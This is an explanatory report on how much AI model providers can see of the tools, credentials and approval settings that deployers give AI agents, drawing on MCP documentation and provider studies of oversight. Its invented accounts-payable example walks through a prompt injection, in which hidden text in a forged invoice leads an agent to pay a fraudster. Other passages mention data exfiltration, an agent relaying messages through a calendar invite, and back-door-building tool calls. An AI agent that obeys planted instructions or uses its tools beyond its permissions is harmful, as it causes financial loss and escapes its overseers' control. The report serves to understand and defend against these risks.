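# What AI model providers can see of the tools and accounts that deployers connect to AI agents

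## Who builds, configures and runs an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, often over many steps. It is usually built on a general-purpose model from a specialist developer, which is responsible for assessing the model's risks. The organisation that uses the agent usually chooses which systems to connect, which accounts the agent uses to access them, and which actions it can take without a person checking first. These choices affect how much damage an error can do. If the model misreads an invoice, an agent with read-only access will produce a wrong summary, but one that can make payments will pay the wrong amount or the wrong party. The developer does not choose what the agent can reach, so it has to assess the model's risks without knowing much of what determines the damage.

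The word "agent" has no settled meaning. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, there is broad agreement that an agent, at a minimum, takes in input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. EU law has no separate category for agents and treats the typical one as a general-purpose model inside an AI system. Replying to a consultation by the US standards agency NIST, the model developer Anthropic (2026) put more weight on choice, saying that agents determine what actions to take and then take them on a user's behalf.

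### The four parties

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the three roles that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, assigns along the chain from model to use. For agents, it helps to add a fourth party, the company that provides each tool or account the agent connects to.

The **model provider** develops the model and makes it available, for example through an API (an interface that other programs send requests to). It decides how to train the model and which safeguards to ship with it.

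The **system provider** builds the model into an AI system and, under its own name, supplies that system or puts it into service for its own use. Its main product is the agent software, which Anthropic calls the "harness". This software sends requests to the model, runs the tools and returns their results to the model. Some system providers sell a finished agent for one job. Others sell an agent platform to which customers add their own tools, and these providers may know little more than the model provider about where the agent is used.

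The **deployer** is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It connects its own databases and accounts to the agent and normally decides how much the agent may do alone.

The **tool operator** runs the connected service, such as a bank, an email host or a finance system. It decides which functions outsiders can call and how finely a customer can divide permissions. Anthropic singles out remotely hosted tools because the operator can change how they behave after a customer has approved them, whereas a locally installed tool stays at a version that the customer can inspect.

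One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic is a model provider, but it is also a tool operator because it runs web search on its own servers for customers who switch it on. It also sells finished agents.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, model providers have more technical expertise and money, while system providers and deployers know more about the context. They argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is used with a particular agent architecture, tool configuration and operating environment, so risk management has to continue in deployment. Anthropic similarly argues that the agent software and the environment where the agent runs, not the model, determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong. As a model developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Gardhouse and colleagues warn of its danger, noting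 that US software companies have at times pushed risk management onto users who had little practical control. Still, the claim is easy to check against how agents work.

### What a tool call is

A language model produces output and nothing else. For an agent to do something, other software has to act on that output. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the process into steps:

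1. The agent software sends the model a request that contains the task and a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs it takes.
2. The model returns a tool call: a structured request that a named tool be run with given inputs.
3. The agent software runs the code behind that tool.
4. It sends the result back to the model, together with the earlier messages.
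5. The model returns a final answer or another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop and adds that the model never receives the customer's code, only the schema and the result. Anthropic's own servers do step 3 for a few tools, such as web search and a sandbox for running code. The company reports that the vast majority of its tool traffic involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

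A tool call may also specify only part of an action. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the application already holds. For example, if the software already has an order number from an earlier menu, the refund tool should not take one from the model, and the code should add it instead. Two identical tool calls can therefore trigger different operations, depending on what the surrounding code supplies.

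### Credentials and autonomy settings

Most useful tools connect to a system that requires a login. A credential is a key, token or account that lets the agent into another system with certain permissions, such as reading records, changing them or moving money. The connected system enforces these permissions. For example, a finance system will reject a payment from an account without permission to make one, whatever the model outputs.

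It is good practice to give an agent only the access its task needs. Anthropic applies this within individual tools too. For example, an agent that needs to make payments may not need to be able to pay arbitrary recipients. Anthropic acknowledges that support for such fine-grained permissions is uneven. A deployer who wants an agent to pay only known suppliers depends on the tool's operator to offer that option.

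An autonomy setting is a rule about which actions the agent may take without a person's approval. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* explains that, for a common type of connected tool, a developer can set a `require_approval` policy that pauses the work until somebody approves the call. Rules can also depend on an amount of money, a type of action or a list of recipients.

Deployers have reasons to loosen these rules. Anthropic observes that if a person has to approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. And when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session (all the requests and actions that belong to one run), people get used to clicking through the prompts, so their approval is no longer much of a check. An autonomy setting is therefore only a rough guide to how much human attention an action receives.

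The tools, credentials and autonomy settings of one deployed agent, taken together, are its configuration.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application with an outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces these connections with one common format. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes MCP as the standard method for connecting agents to tools. When the Model Context Protocol project (2026) announced a major revision in July 2026, it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The protocol is plainly common, although downloads don't show exactly how many agents are in use.

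The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three components: the host, the server and the client. The host is the AI application, here the agent software. The server is a program that offers tools, and it runs on the same machine as the host or on the tool operator's platform. The host creates one client for each server to hold the connection. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request and receives the names, descriptions and input schemas of the available tools. The host merges these into a single list for the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.

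That list can depend on the caller's credentials. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so two deployers connected to the same server may have agents with different tools. Authorisation was optional in the protocol's November 2025 revision, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025).

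The standard also lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and agent software can use these marks to decide when to ask for approval. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed that the marks are hints. A server can falsely mark a tool as read-only when it in fact deletes files. Unmarked tools count as potentially destructive by default, but many servers don't mark their tools, and applications differ in how strictly they follow the default. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but its editors acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce such principles, which leaves enforcement to whoever builds and configures the agent.

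The March post says a tool for searching email can't be judged safe or dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on what else the agent has in the same session. The maintainers use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data if an attacker plants instructions in something it reads. Users of MCP routinely combine tools from several servers, and no single tool operator sees the combination.

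### An invented example: the accounts-payable agent

Consider a manufacturer that receives several hundred invoices a month. The company and its agent are invented, but nothing in the set-up is exotic. The manufacturer has built an accounts-payable agent on a model that it reaches through the model provider's API. The agent has three tools:

- `read_invoice` returns the text of an invoice from the company's inbox.
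- `lookup_supplier` returns a supplier's record from the finance system.
- `create_payment` takes a supplier number, a bank account, an amount and an invoice number, and creates a payment.

The agent accesses the finance system through a service account, which belongs to a piece of software instead of an employee. The account can read supplier records and make payments. The manufacturer's agent software sends payments of up to 5,000 euros automatically and holds larger ones until someone in the finance department approves them.

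Now a forged invoice for 40,000 euros arrives. It bears the name of a real supplier, a new bank account, and a line of white-on-white text to the effect that the supplier has already confirmed the change. This is prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads, and Anthropic's view is that agents have no reliable way to tell such instructions from legitimate content. Suppose the attack works. The model outputs a call to `create_payment` for 40,000 euros to the forger's account. What follows depends on the configuration:

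| Configuration | Result of the same tool call |
|---|---|
| As described | The payment waits for a person, who may or may not notice the new bank account |
| Read-only service account | The finance system refuses the payment |
| Account in a test copy of the finance system | A payment appears in the copy and no money moves |
| No approval limit | 40,000 euros leave the company |

The model is the same in every row, with the same training and the same results in its developer's safety tests. Anthropic describes the general case as an identical failure with different consequences.

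The safer rows still carry risks. A read-only agent handles suppliers' bank details, and if somebody later adds a tool for sending email, a planted instruction could make the agent send those details out. The test account is harmless only until an employee swaps in the live credential, which may take a minute and leaves the three tool definitions unchanged. The approval limit applies to each payment, not to the total, so ten forged invoices of 4,900 euros would take 49,000 euros out of the company without anyone's approval. A better defence against this fraud might be to redesign the tool so that `create_payment` takes no bank account from the model and pays only into the account on the supplier's record.

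The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the example shows how someone can know one without the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the model accepts one forged invoice of this kind in a thousand. With no approval limit, the expected loss is 40 euros per forged invoice. With a reviewer who catches nine bad payments in ten, it is 4 euros, and with a read-only account it is zero. A model provider can roughly estimate the one-in-a-thousand rate by testing, but the rate will change with the model's instructions and tools. The value of the invoices, the rights of the service account and the alertness of the reviewer depend on the manufacturer.

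### One company in two roles

The manufacturer is both system provider and deployer, and the Act attaches different duties to each role. Under Article 3, a provider includes a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, and "putting into service" covers supply for the company's own use. A company that has someone else develop the system can be its provider on the same terms, so hiring a consultancy to write the agent software would not by itself change the manufacturer's position. The manufacturer is also the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) the same way. The guidelines allow for an organisation that develops a generative system in-house and then uses it.

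If the manufacturer had bought a ready-made accounts-payable agent, the seller would be the system provider and the manufacturer only the deployer. The seller would have written `create_payment`, but the manufacturer would still have issued the service account and probably set the 5,000-euro limit, so each company would have chosen part of the configuration. Because the manufacturer built the agent itself, it chose nearly all of the configuration, except for anything the finance system's operator changes on its own side.

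## What a model provider can and cannot see in an agent's requests

The model provider did not help configure the manufacturer's agent, so on a plain API it can learn about the tools, the service account and the 5,000-euro limit only from the requests that the agent software sends. These requests contain plenty of text about invoices and suppliers but little about permissions, and often nothing about what happened after the model's last output.

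### One payment, request by request

Suppose a genuine supplier sends an invoice for 4,200 euros. The manufacturer uses the provider's API without any extras and runs all three tools itself.

The agent software's first request contains the manufacturer's instructions to the model, the definitions of the three tools and the task. It also includes the manufacturer's API key, which identifies the customer. Anyone reading the request would guess that it came from an accounts-payable agent, and that the agent can make payments, because one of the tools is for that. But the request doesn't include the credential for the finance system, since only the software that contacts the finance system needs it. The finance system holds the list of what that credential permits. The 5,000-euro limit is set in the manufacturer's code, so the provider learns of it only if someone also wrote it into the instructions.

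The model returns a call to `read_invoice`. The software fetches the invoice and sends its text in a second request, along with the earlier messages. A third request adds the supplier's record. The provider has now received the supplier's name, bank details and prices. It has learned a good deal about the manufacturer's business but still knows nothing for certain about the agent's permissions.

Next, the model outputs the call that matters:

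```json
{
  "name": "create_payment",
  "input": {
    "supplier_number": "S-2041",
    "bank_account": "(the supplier's account number)",
    "amount_eur": 4200,
    "invoice_number": "7731"
  }
}
```

The provider knows exactly what the model requested, because the provider's own servers generated the output. It doesn't know whether the manufacturer's software then runs the call, holds it for approval, alters it or ignores it. A call can also do more than its name suggests. OpenAI advises developers to combine functions that always run one after the other, so `create_payment` might also release the payment to the bank, and the tool's description needn't mention the release.

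The software may then send back a result. OpenAI lets the developer choose the format, which can be structured data, an error code or plain text. If the manufacturer's software returns the word "accepted", that could mean that the money has moved, that the payment is waiting in a queue, or that a test copy of the finance system has recorded a practice payment. An error such as "this account may not create payments" is more informative because it reveals a limit of the credential, while a success shows only that no limit blocked this one action.

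If a payment is the agent's last step, the software does not need to call the model again, so the provider may see the tool call but never its result. Similarly, Anthropic cannot determine whether the financial trades its model orders are executed, according to its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

The time between a tool call and its result is a weak clue to whether a person approved the call. If the result comes back within half a second, nobody read the call first. If a payment call takes twenty minutes, an employee may have approved it, or the finance system may have been slow.

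### Two configurations with identical requests

Timing does not help the provider when the check comes after the reply. In two possible versions of the manufacturer's set-up, the finance system answers "accepted" as soon as it receives a payment of 4,200 euros.

- In version A, the finance system sends the money immediately.
- In version B, it adds the payment to a batch. At five o'clock an employee compares the batch with the supplier register and releases it.

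The agent software sends identical requests with identical delays in both versions, so the provider can't tell them apart, however well it analyzes the traffic. But if the invoice is forged and the model accepts it, the mistake costs 4,200 euros in version A, while in version B the employee may still stop the payment.

The manufacturer could describe its controls in the instructions to the model, for example by saying that a person checks every payment before release. The provider would then have a statement about the control, which is weaker evidence than the control itself. The employee who did the checking may have since left, or a developer may have written the sentence only to stop the model from asking for confirmation. The instructions may also leave out controls that do exist. Anthropic warns that an agent that seems to act alone, judging by its API traffic, may be subject to later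 human review that Anthropic cannot observe.

### Why separate requests are hard to join into sessions

The provider would understand an agent better if it could see a whole session instead of one request at a time. On a plain API, the provider's servers handle each request separately and need no record of earlier ones, because the agent software resends the history each time.

That repetition might seem to solve the problem. A request from late in a session contains most of what went before, and a provider could look for pairs in which one request begins with the full text of another. This would work for a simple agent that only ever adds to its history. It breaks down in several ordinary situations:

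- Long histories cost money and eventually exceed what the model can process, so agent software often shortens or summarises them. The next request then no longer begins with the text of the last one.
- Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own history. Nothing in the requests has to show that they belong to the same task.
- Different sessions can start identically. Every session of the manufacturer's agent opens with the same instructions and tool definitions.
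- An agent may use models from more than one provider, in which case each provider receives only some of the requests.

Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably group the independent requests on its public API into sessions, and it calls for industry-wide research on how to do so while preserving privacy.

Developers can show the provider which requests belong together. With OpenAI's Responses API, a developer can include the previous response's identifier in a new request, which creates a chain that OpenAI can follow. Developers can instead resend the earlier material, which OpenAI recommends to those who want the most control over what the model receives. Whether the provider can see a session therefore depends partly on a programming choice that the developer probably made for other reasons.

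Good security practice can make it harder for a provider to see what an agent is doing. For a task that compares public company news with private customer records, OpenAI suggests two separate requests. The first has only web search enabled. The developer then passes the relevant facts into a second request, which can search the customer records but not the web. This keeps private data out of web queries, because no single request has access to both. But the provider then receives two ordinary requests and may have no way to tell that they belong to the same task.

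Some patterns appear only across sessions. The agent handles each of the ten forged invoices of 4,900 euros in its own session, and each session looks like routine bookkeeping. The provider can tell from the API key that all ten came from the same customer, but it has to keep and compare the requests to notice that the ten payments went to accounts not used before. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues more generally that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then discarding it isn't enough. Anthropic also uses this argument to justify storing customers' data for a time, which many of those customers dislike.

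An API key may identify the company that runs an agent platform rather than the business that deploys the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Thirteen were platforms on which businesses automate their own workflows. If the company behind such a platform uses one API key for all its customers, the model provider may see one large customer instead of thousands of deployers with different accounts and approval rules.

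### How the view changes with the access route

The table compares the plain API with the other main ways to use a model, as documented in late 2026. "Reach the provider" means that the provider's systems process the text. Contract terms determine whether the provider may store the text or let staff read it.

| Route | Prompts and tool calls | Credentials for connected systems | Requests joined into sessions | Evidence that an action happened |
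|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own agent product | Reach the provider | Provider stores those for remote connectors; local ones stay on the user's device | Yes | Tool results inside the product |
| Provider-hosted tools and connectors | Reach the provider | Pass through the provider, which may also store them | Yes on a managed agent service; otherwise only if the developer links them | The tool's own reply |
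| Plain API | Reach the provider | Stay with the deployer | Not reliably | Whatever the deployer's software reports |
| Cloud platform, model run by the cloud company | Stay with the cloud company | Stay with the deployer | No | None |
| Cloud platform, model run by its provider | Reach the provider | As on the plain API, unless the deployer adds a hosted connector | Not reliably | As on the plain API |
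| Downloadable weights | Stay with whoever runs the model | Stay with the deployer | No | None |

A company that supplies both the model and the agent software can see the most. Anthropic, for example, can follow sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code, from start to finish. Because the product includes the approval prompts, Anthropic can also see when users let the agent proceed without asking and when they interrupt it. For a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. But if the agent runs a command that publishes a new version of a website, Anthropic may receive the command and its output, and these might not show whether the site is a hobby page or a bank's.

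**Managed agent services.** Anthropic and OpenAI now also run the agent software for customers who want to configure an agent without building the loop that runs it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, a customer registers the agent's model, instructions and tools once, then starts sessions that refer to this definition. Anthropic stores each session's history on its servers, so it doesn't have to work out which requests belong to the same session. A customer can run the sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent executes commands, on its own infrastructure, but Anthropic still keeps the session history.

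**Cloud platforms.** Large companies often buy access to a model through the cloud platform they already use. What the model provider can see then depends on who runs the model. On Amazon Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon's cloud business AWS, AWS runs it. AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock does not currently share customers' content with model providers. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to three recent models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and AWS staff carry out that review. AWS can therefore examine the traffic, although it isn't the company responsible for assessing the model.

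This arrangement is recent. When Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, AWS required customers to opt into sharing their data with the model provider to use it. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's entire value lay in being a neutral place between companies and model providers (InfoQ, 2026). AWS has since replaced the requirement with its own review. What Anthropic could see of these agents therefore changed within months, without any change to the agents.

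Microsoft Foundry, a competing platform, differs from Bedrock in that, according to Microsoft, Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* adds that, for deployments on Microsoft's infrastructure, prompts and outputs stay there, including content that Anthropic's safety systems flag for its review. Scores from those safety systems, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. If the manufacturer moved its agent from Bedrock to Foundry, Anthropic would go from receiving none of the invoices to processing all of them. AWS customers can also buy a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, which offers Anthropic's managed agents, so the cloud company's name alone isn't enough to tell what Anthropic can see.

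**Downloadable weights.** Some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer then receives no requests unless the person running the model chooses to send them. If a cloud company hosts the weights, that company processes the requests, but it may keep less than it does for other models. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's other models on the platform but not for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

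### What a provider gains and holds with hosted connectors

When Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, sometimes several for one request, it can see the searches and their results, but no customer account is involved. With a provider-hosted connector, the provider's servers contact an outside service in the customer's name.

OpenAI can connect a model to a tool operator's server through the Model Context Protocol. The developer's request contains the server's address, a setting for approvals and, if the server requires a login, an access token. OpenAI then fetches the list of tools from the server, sends it the model's calls and passes the replies to the model. Anthropic's *MCP connector* describes a similar arrangement, in which the developer can enable or disable individual tools.

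Suppose the manufacturer's finance system offers such a server, and the manufacturer switches to a hosted connector. The provider would then know which finance system the agent uses and which tools the developer has enabled. It would also receive the finance system's own reply to `create_payment`, where before it received only the manufacturer's version.

The provider can also see the approval setting. By default, OpenAI asks for approval before it shares data with the server, and the developer's software must respond for each call. The provider can see that an approval arrived but not who gave it, and a developer could write code that approves every call automatically.

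Versions A and B from earlier would still look identical to the provider, because the finance system returns "accepted" in both and the five o'clock check happens inside that system. A test account and a live account may also share one server address and differ only in the token.

A provider that holds a token may not know what it permits. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder grant a program access through a token with named permissions, or scopes. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a guide to storing credentials for managed agents, includes an example for the messaging service Slack with one scope for reading channels and another for writing messages. From these scopes, the provider can see what the agent is allowed to do. But the guide also covers fixed keys, for which the customer enters only a server address and the key. Anthropic stores credentials as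 supplied and doesn't validate them until a session uses them. So it may hold a key to the manufacturer's finance system without any description of what the key permits there.

A provider with this better view may also hold access to its customers' accounts, to an extent that depends on the design. For its Responses API, OpenAI doesn't store the token that grants access, so the developer has to send it with every request. For connectors in its Claude apps, Anthropic keeps tokens in a vault until the customer disconnects the service. It encrypts them, restricts and logs staff access, and promises to use them only to fulfil the customer's requests. With managed agents, a customer can also give Anthropic what it needs to renew an expired token, so that access continues after the original token expires.

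These safeguards address misuse by the provider's staff and theft from storage, but they do less about a token that permits too much. When a connector doesn't specify the scopes it needs, Anthropic requests those that the service's login system publishes, and it acknowledges that these may be broader than necessary. OpenAI's built-in connectors for popular services, which it is phasing out for newer models, can also require broader access than their tools use. Every Gmail tool it lists only reads mail or profile data, yet the mail tools require the `gmail.modify` scope. A provider that judged the agent by its tools would conclude that it can only read, but a thief with the token could do more.

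Shared credentials are a further weakness. In Anthropic's managed service, anyone with an API key for a workspace can start a session that uses the credentials stored there. A leaked key would let an outsider run an agent with the manufacturer's payment account, whereas on a plain API the same key would give access only to the model. For some connectors, Anthropic is also testing a system in which an organisation's owner enters one credential and Claude sends it with every call by anyone in the organisation. The tool operator then can't use the credential to tell which employee's call led to a payment.

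A deployer can limit what it gives the provider. According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, customers can choose whether the connection starts from OpenAI's servers or from their own environment. *MCP connections* also recommends a trusted proxy, an intermediary program that adds the credential outside the environment, to keep the credential away from code that the agent writes. If the manufacturer ran the proxy, OpenAI would never hold the finance system's credential. OpenAI would still hold whatever gives access to the proxy, but the manufacturer could restrict that access to payments to known suppliers and cancel it at any time.

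Providers are extending connectors to systems they previously couldn't reach. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced tunnels to MCP servers inside a customer's private network, such as those that provide access to internal databases, and OpenAI has an equivalent. Providers could therefore see more of the systems that determine an agent's risk, and more of those systems would accept calls from the provider's servers.

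Hosting also gives the provider some control over the tools. Anthropic lists a finance connector in its directory only if the connector requires the user's explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions. Customers can bypass the directory and add connectors Anthropic hasn't verified, so the rule covers only some of the tools in use.

### When an agent gains a tool or an account mid-task

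A configuration can change while the agent is working. How much the provider notices depends on what changed.

A provider can spot a new tool on a plain API comparatively easily, because the software has to describe the tool in a request before the model can use it. The same request usually contains the session's history. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has looked up ten suppliers' bank details when the software adds a tool for sending email. The next request contains both the bank details and the email tool, so the provider could in principle flag the combination, which a check at the start of the session would have missed.

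The list of tools in a request isn't always complete, however. To keep the model accurate, OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and provides a search feature for loading others when the model needs them. The deployer's software can hold the other functions back and supply them later in the interaction, so an early request may show only a fraction of what the agent will eventually be able to do.

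A tool on a remote server can change without any new entry in the server's tool list. OpenAI doesn't fetch that list again while it remains in the conversation. This saves time, but in a long session the provider's record may describe earlier versions of the tools.

General-purpose tools make it even harder for a provider to tell what an agent can do. An agent with a tool for running commands can install a program or read a file, and the tool list will still show one tool. OpenAI cautions that when a customer supplies a credential to an MCP server running inside the agent's environment, code running there can read it. An agent that can execute code might therefore start using an account that nobody meant to give it. The provider might receive the commands involved, but a person or an automated system would have to recognise what they meant.

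An agent can find a new use for a tool it already has. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to email but relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent's tools and permissions have not changed, but it now has a way to send information to someone else.

A change of account is the hardest change for a provider to detect. On a plain API, the credential never passes through the provider, so the provider can't tell when someone replaces it. Storing the credential in a vault hosted by the provider doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic looks up stored credentials again at intervals during a session, so a replacement takes effect without a restart. This helps a customer cancel a leaked key quickly, but it also means that an employee of the manufacturer could replace a test key with a live one while the agent is processing invoices.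 Anthropic would have a record that the stored credential had changed, but the first real payment would look the same as the test payments before it.

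## What studies show about how deployed agents are configured

A provider can look for patterns across thousands of customers even when it can't check one customer's approval limit. For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and estimated how many came from agents with safeguards, how many involved a person and how many did something irreversible. It treated each call separately because it can't reliably join API requests into sessions.

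Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the calls themselves, so they had Claude classify them. Claude worked from the customer's instructions and the history that came with each call. It produced these estimates:

- 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions.
- 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way.
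- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The word "appeared" matters in all three because Claude could judge only by the text of the requests. It would probably find no safeguard on the manufacturer's payment of 4,200 euros, although the manufacturer has an approval limit. An outdated sentence in the instructions could also lead it to find a human check that no longer exists. Nor could it tell whether the finance system would hold the payment long enough for anyone to stop it.

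The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample alone, and Anthropic notes that a single error in a high-risk action can have serious consequences.

### What the figure for human involvement measures

When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, it found that most of the errors were calls labelled as involving a person when none was involved. When Claude labelled a call as having no person involved, it was nearly always right. The errors arose because many requests contain text written by someone who has no control over the agent, such as a forum user whose messages the agent moderates or a supplier whose invoice it reads.

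Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. In a hypothetical case where Claude wrongly found a person in one in five of the calls that had none, the true share would be about 66%. False positives among the other 34% would add nearly 7 points, bringing the total to 73%.

But this upper bound applies only to human involvement visible in the requests. If an employee reviews an agent's payments only at the end of the day, Claude would label those payments unsupervised, and a person checking the label against the same text would agree. The share of actions that somebody checks at some point could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

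Tests also make the figures harder to interpret. Anthropic grouped similar calls and had Claude score them from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The riskiest groups included calls, scored 6.0 for risk on average, to build back doors that steal API keys and are disguised as ordinary features. Anthropic believes that many of these were security evaluations, but its labels don't distinguish tests from real actions. Excluding tests could raise or lower the 73%, because unattended tests lower it and tests with a simulated user may raise it if Claude mistakes that user for a real person.

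The scores are rough. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level and uses the scores only to compare actions with one another. Automated cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. That risk score might be fair for practice trades or small sums, but would be far too low for an agent with access to a company's reserves. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous set-up that only one or two companies use would not appear among the published examples.

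Human involvement was lower on harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws without help. Anthropic offers two likely reasons: approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. It can't test the second reason on its API because it can't measure how experienced those users are.

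### Why a share of calls isn't a share of deployments

Anthropic sampled calls, so an agent that makes many calls counts many times. Imagine ten deployments, nine of which make 10 calls each while the tenth makes 910. The tenth deployment accounts for 91% of all calls, and its configuration largely determines the average:

| Who has a person approving every call | Share of calls with a person | Share of deployments with a person |
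|---|---|---|
| Only the large deployment | 91% | 10% |
| Only the nine small deployments | 9% | 90% |

With nearly a million calls, Anthropic could estimate the share of calls in each field of work to within half a percentage point, but even a sample that large doesn't give the same precision about the companies making the calls. Anthropic also cautions that its method overrepresents work with many steps in a row, such as repeated file edits.

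The large deployments are often in programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled calls, while finance, sales, customer service and similar fields had at most a few per cent each. A programming agent may edit and test the same file dozens of times, whereas the manufacturer's agent makes three calls per invoice, only one of which moves money. The 73% therefore largely describes programmers, who may supervise their agents quite differently from how a finance department would.

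A share of calls is the right measure for some questions, such as how much of a provider's traffic runs unsupervised. To find out how many companies let a payment agent run without an approval step, the provider would have to count each deployment once. Anthropic could come closer to that by counting each customer once, though an agent platform with many deployers would still count as one customer.

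### What whole sessions show in Claude Code

The same study includes data from Claude Code, where Anthropic doesn't have to infer the approval setting from text. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to more than 40% by around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise, but watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. That is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

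Much of this would be invisible to the provider on the public API. The requests may look the same whether a user is watching an agent closely without needing to interrupt it or isn't watching at all.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. Anthropic grouped 500,000 completed turns by the reason Claude stopped. In 12%, Claude asked for missing credentials, tokens or access, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action. These figures measure how often an agent lacked access it needed, but not how often it had access it didn't need, which is the greater concern for safety.

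The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures all come from one product used mainly for software, where people can test the result before they release it. Anthropic warns that the pattern may differ in fields where checking the agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

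An agent may influence a decision even when a person clearly takes part in it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, who did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the agent picking the better option can't explain the agreement. Someone who follows the agent that often is a weaker check than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests, although following it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since judgement calls often have more than one reasonable answer.

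Time also limits how closely people can supervise agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic's staff use agents unusually heavily, so this figure isn't typical, though it may indicate what is coming. There is little other evidence on how people supervise agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, notes that empirical research has only begun to look at real workplaces and that most earlier experiments used artificial checking tasks.

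### Later studies of tools and use

Two OpenAI studies from 2026 cover how much people use agents in more detail than what they let agents do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. More than 10% of users ran three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week, which makes it harder to supervise each one closely. The paper measured how intensively people used Codex by output, task complexity, running time, reusable instructions and the number of agents running at once. None of these measures shows which accounts an agent could use or which of its actions needed approval.

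OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports on the use of plugins, which can connect an agent to a company's data and tools. At companies in the top tenth by AI use, 21% of active users used plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical companies. OpenAI writes that the top companies set clear rules for what agents may access, when they may act and how people review riskier decisions. It gives no figures, so readers can't tell how many of those companies have such rules or whether other companies lack them.

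Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company has also begun to measure the oversight of agents on its own systems. Anthropic is both the model provider and the deployer of these agents, so it can look up their permissions directly. A model provider can't do this for the manufacturer's agent.

Researchers outside AI companies can study the supply of tools instead. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available tools for the Model Context Protocol and sorted them by what they do. The share of tool use involving tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these tools served medium-stakes work, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing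 area with higher stakes.

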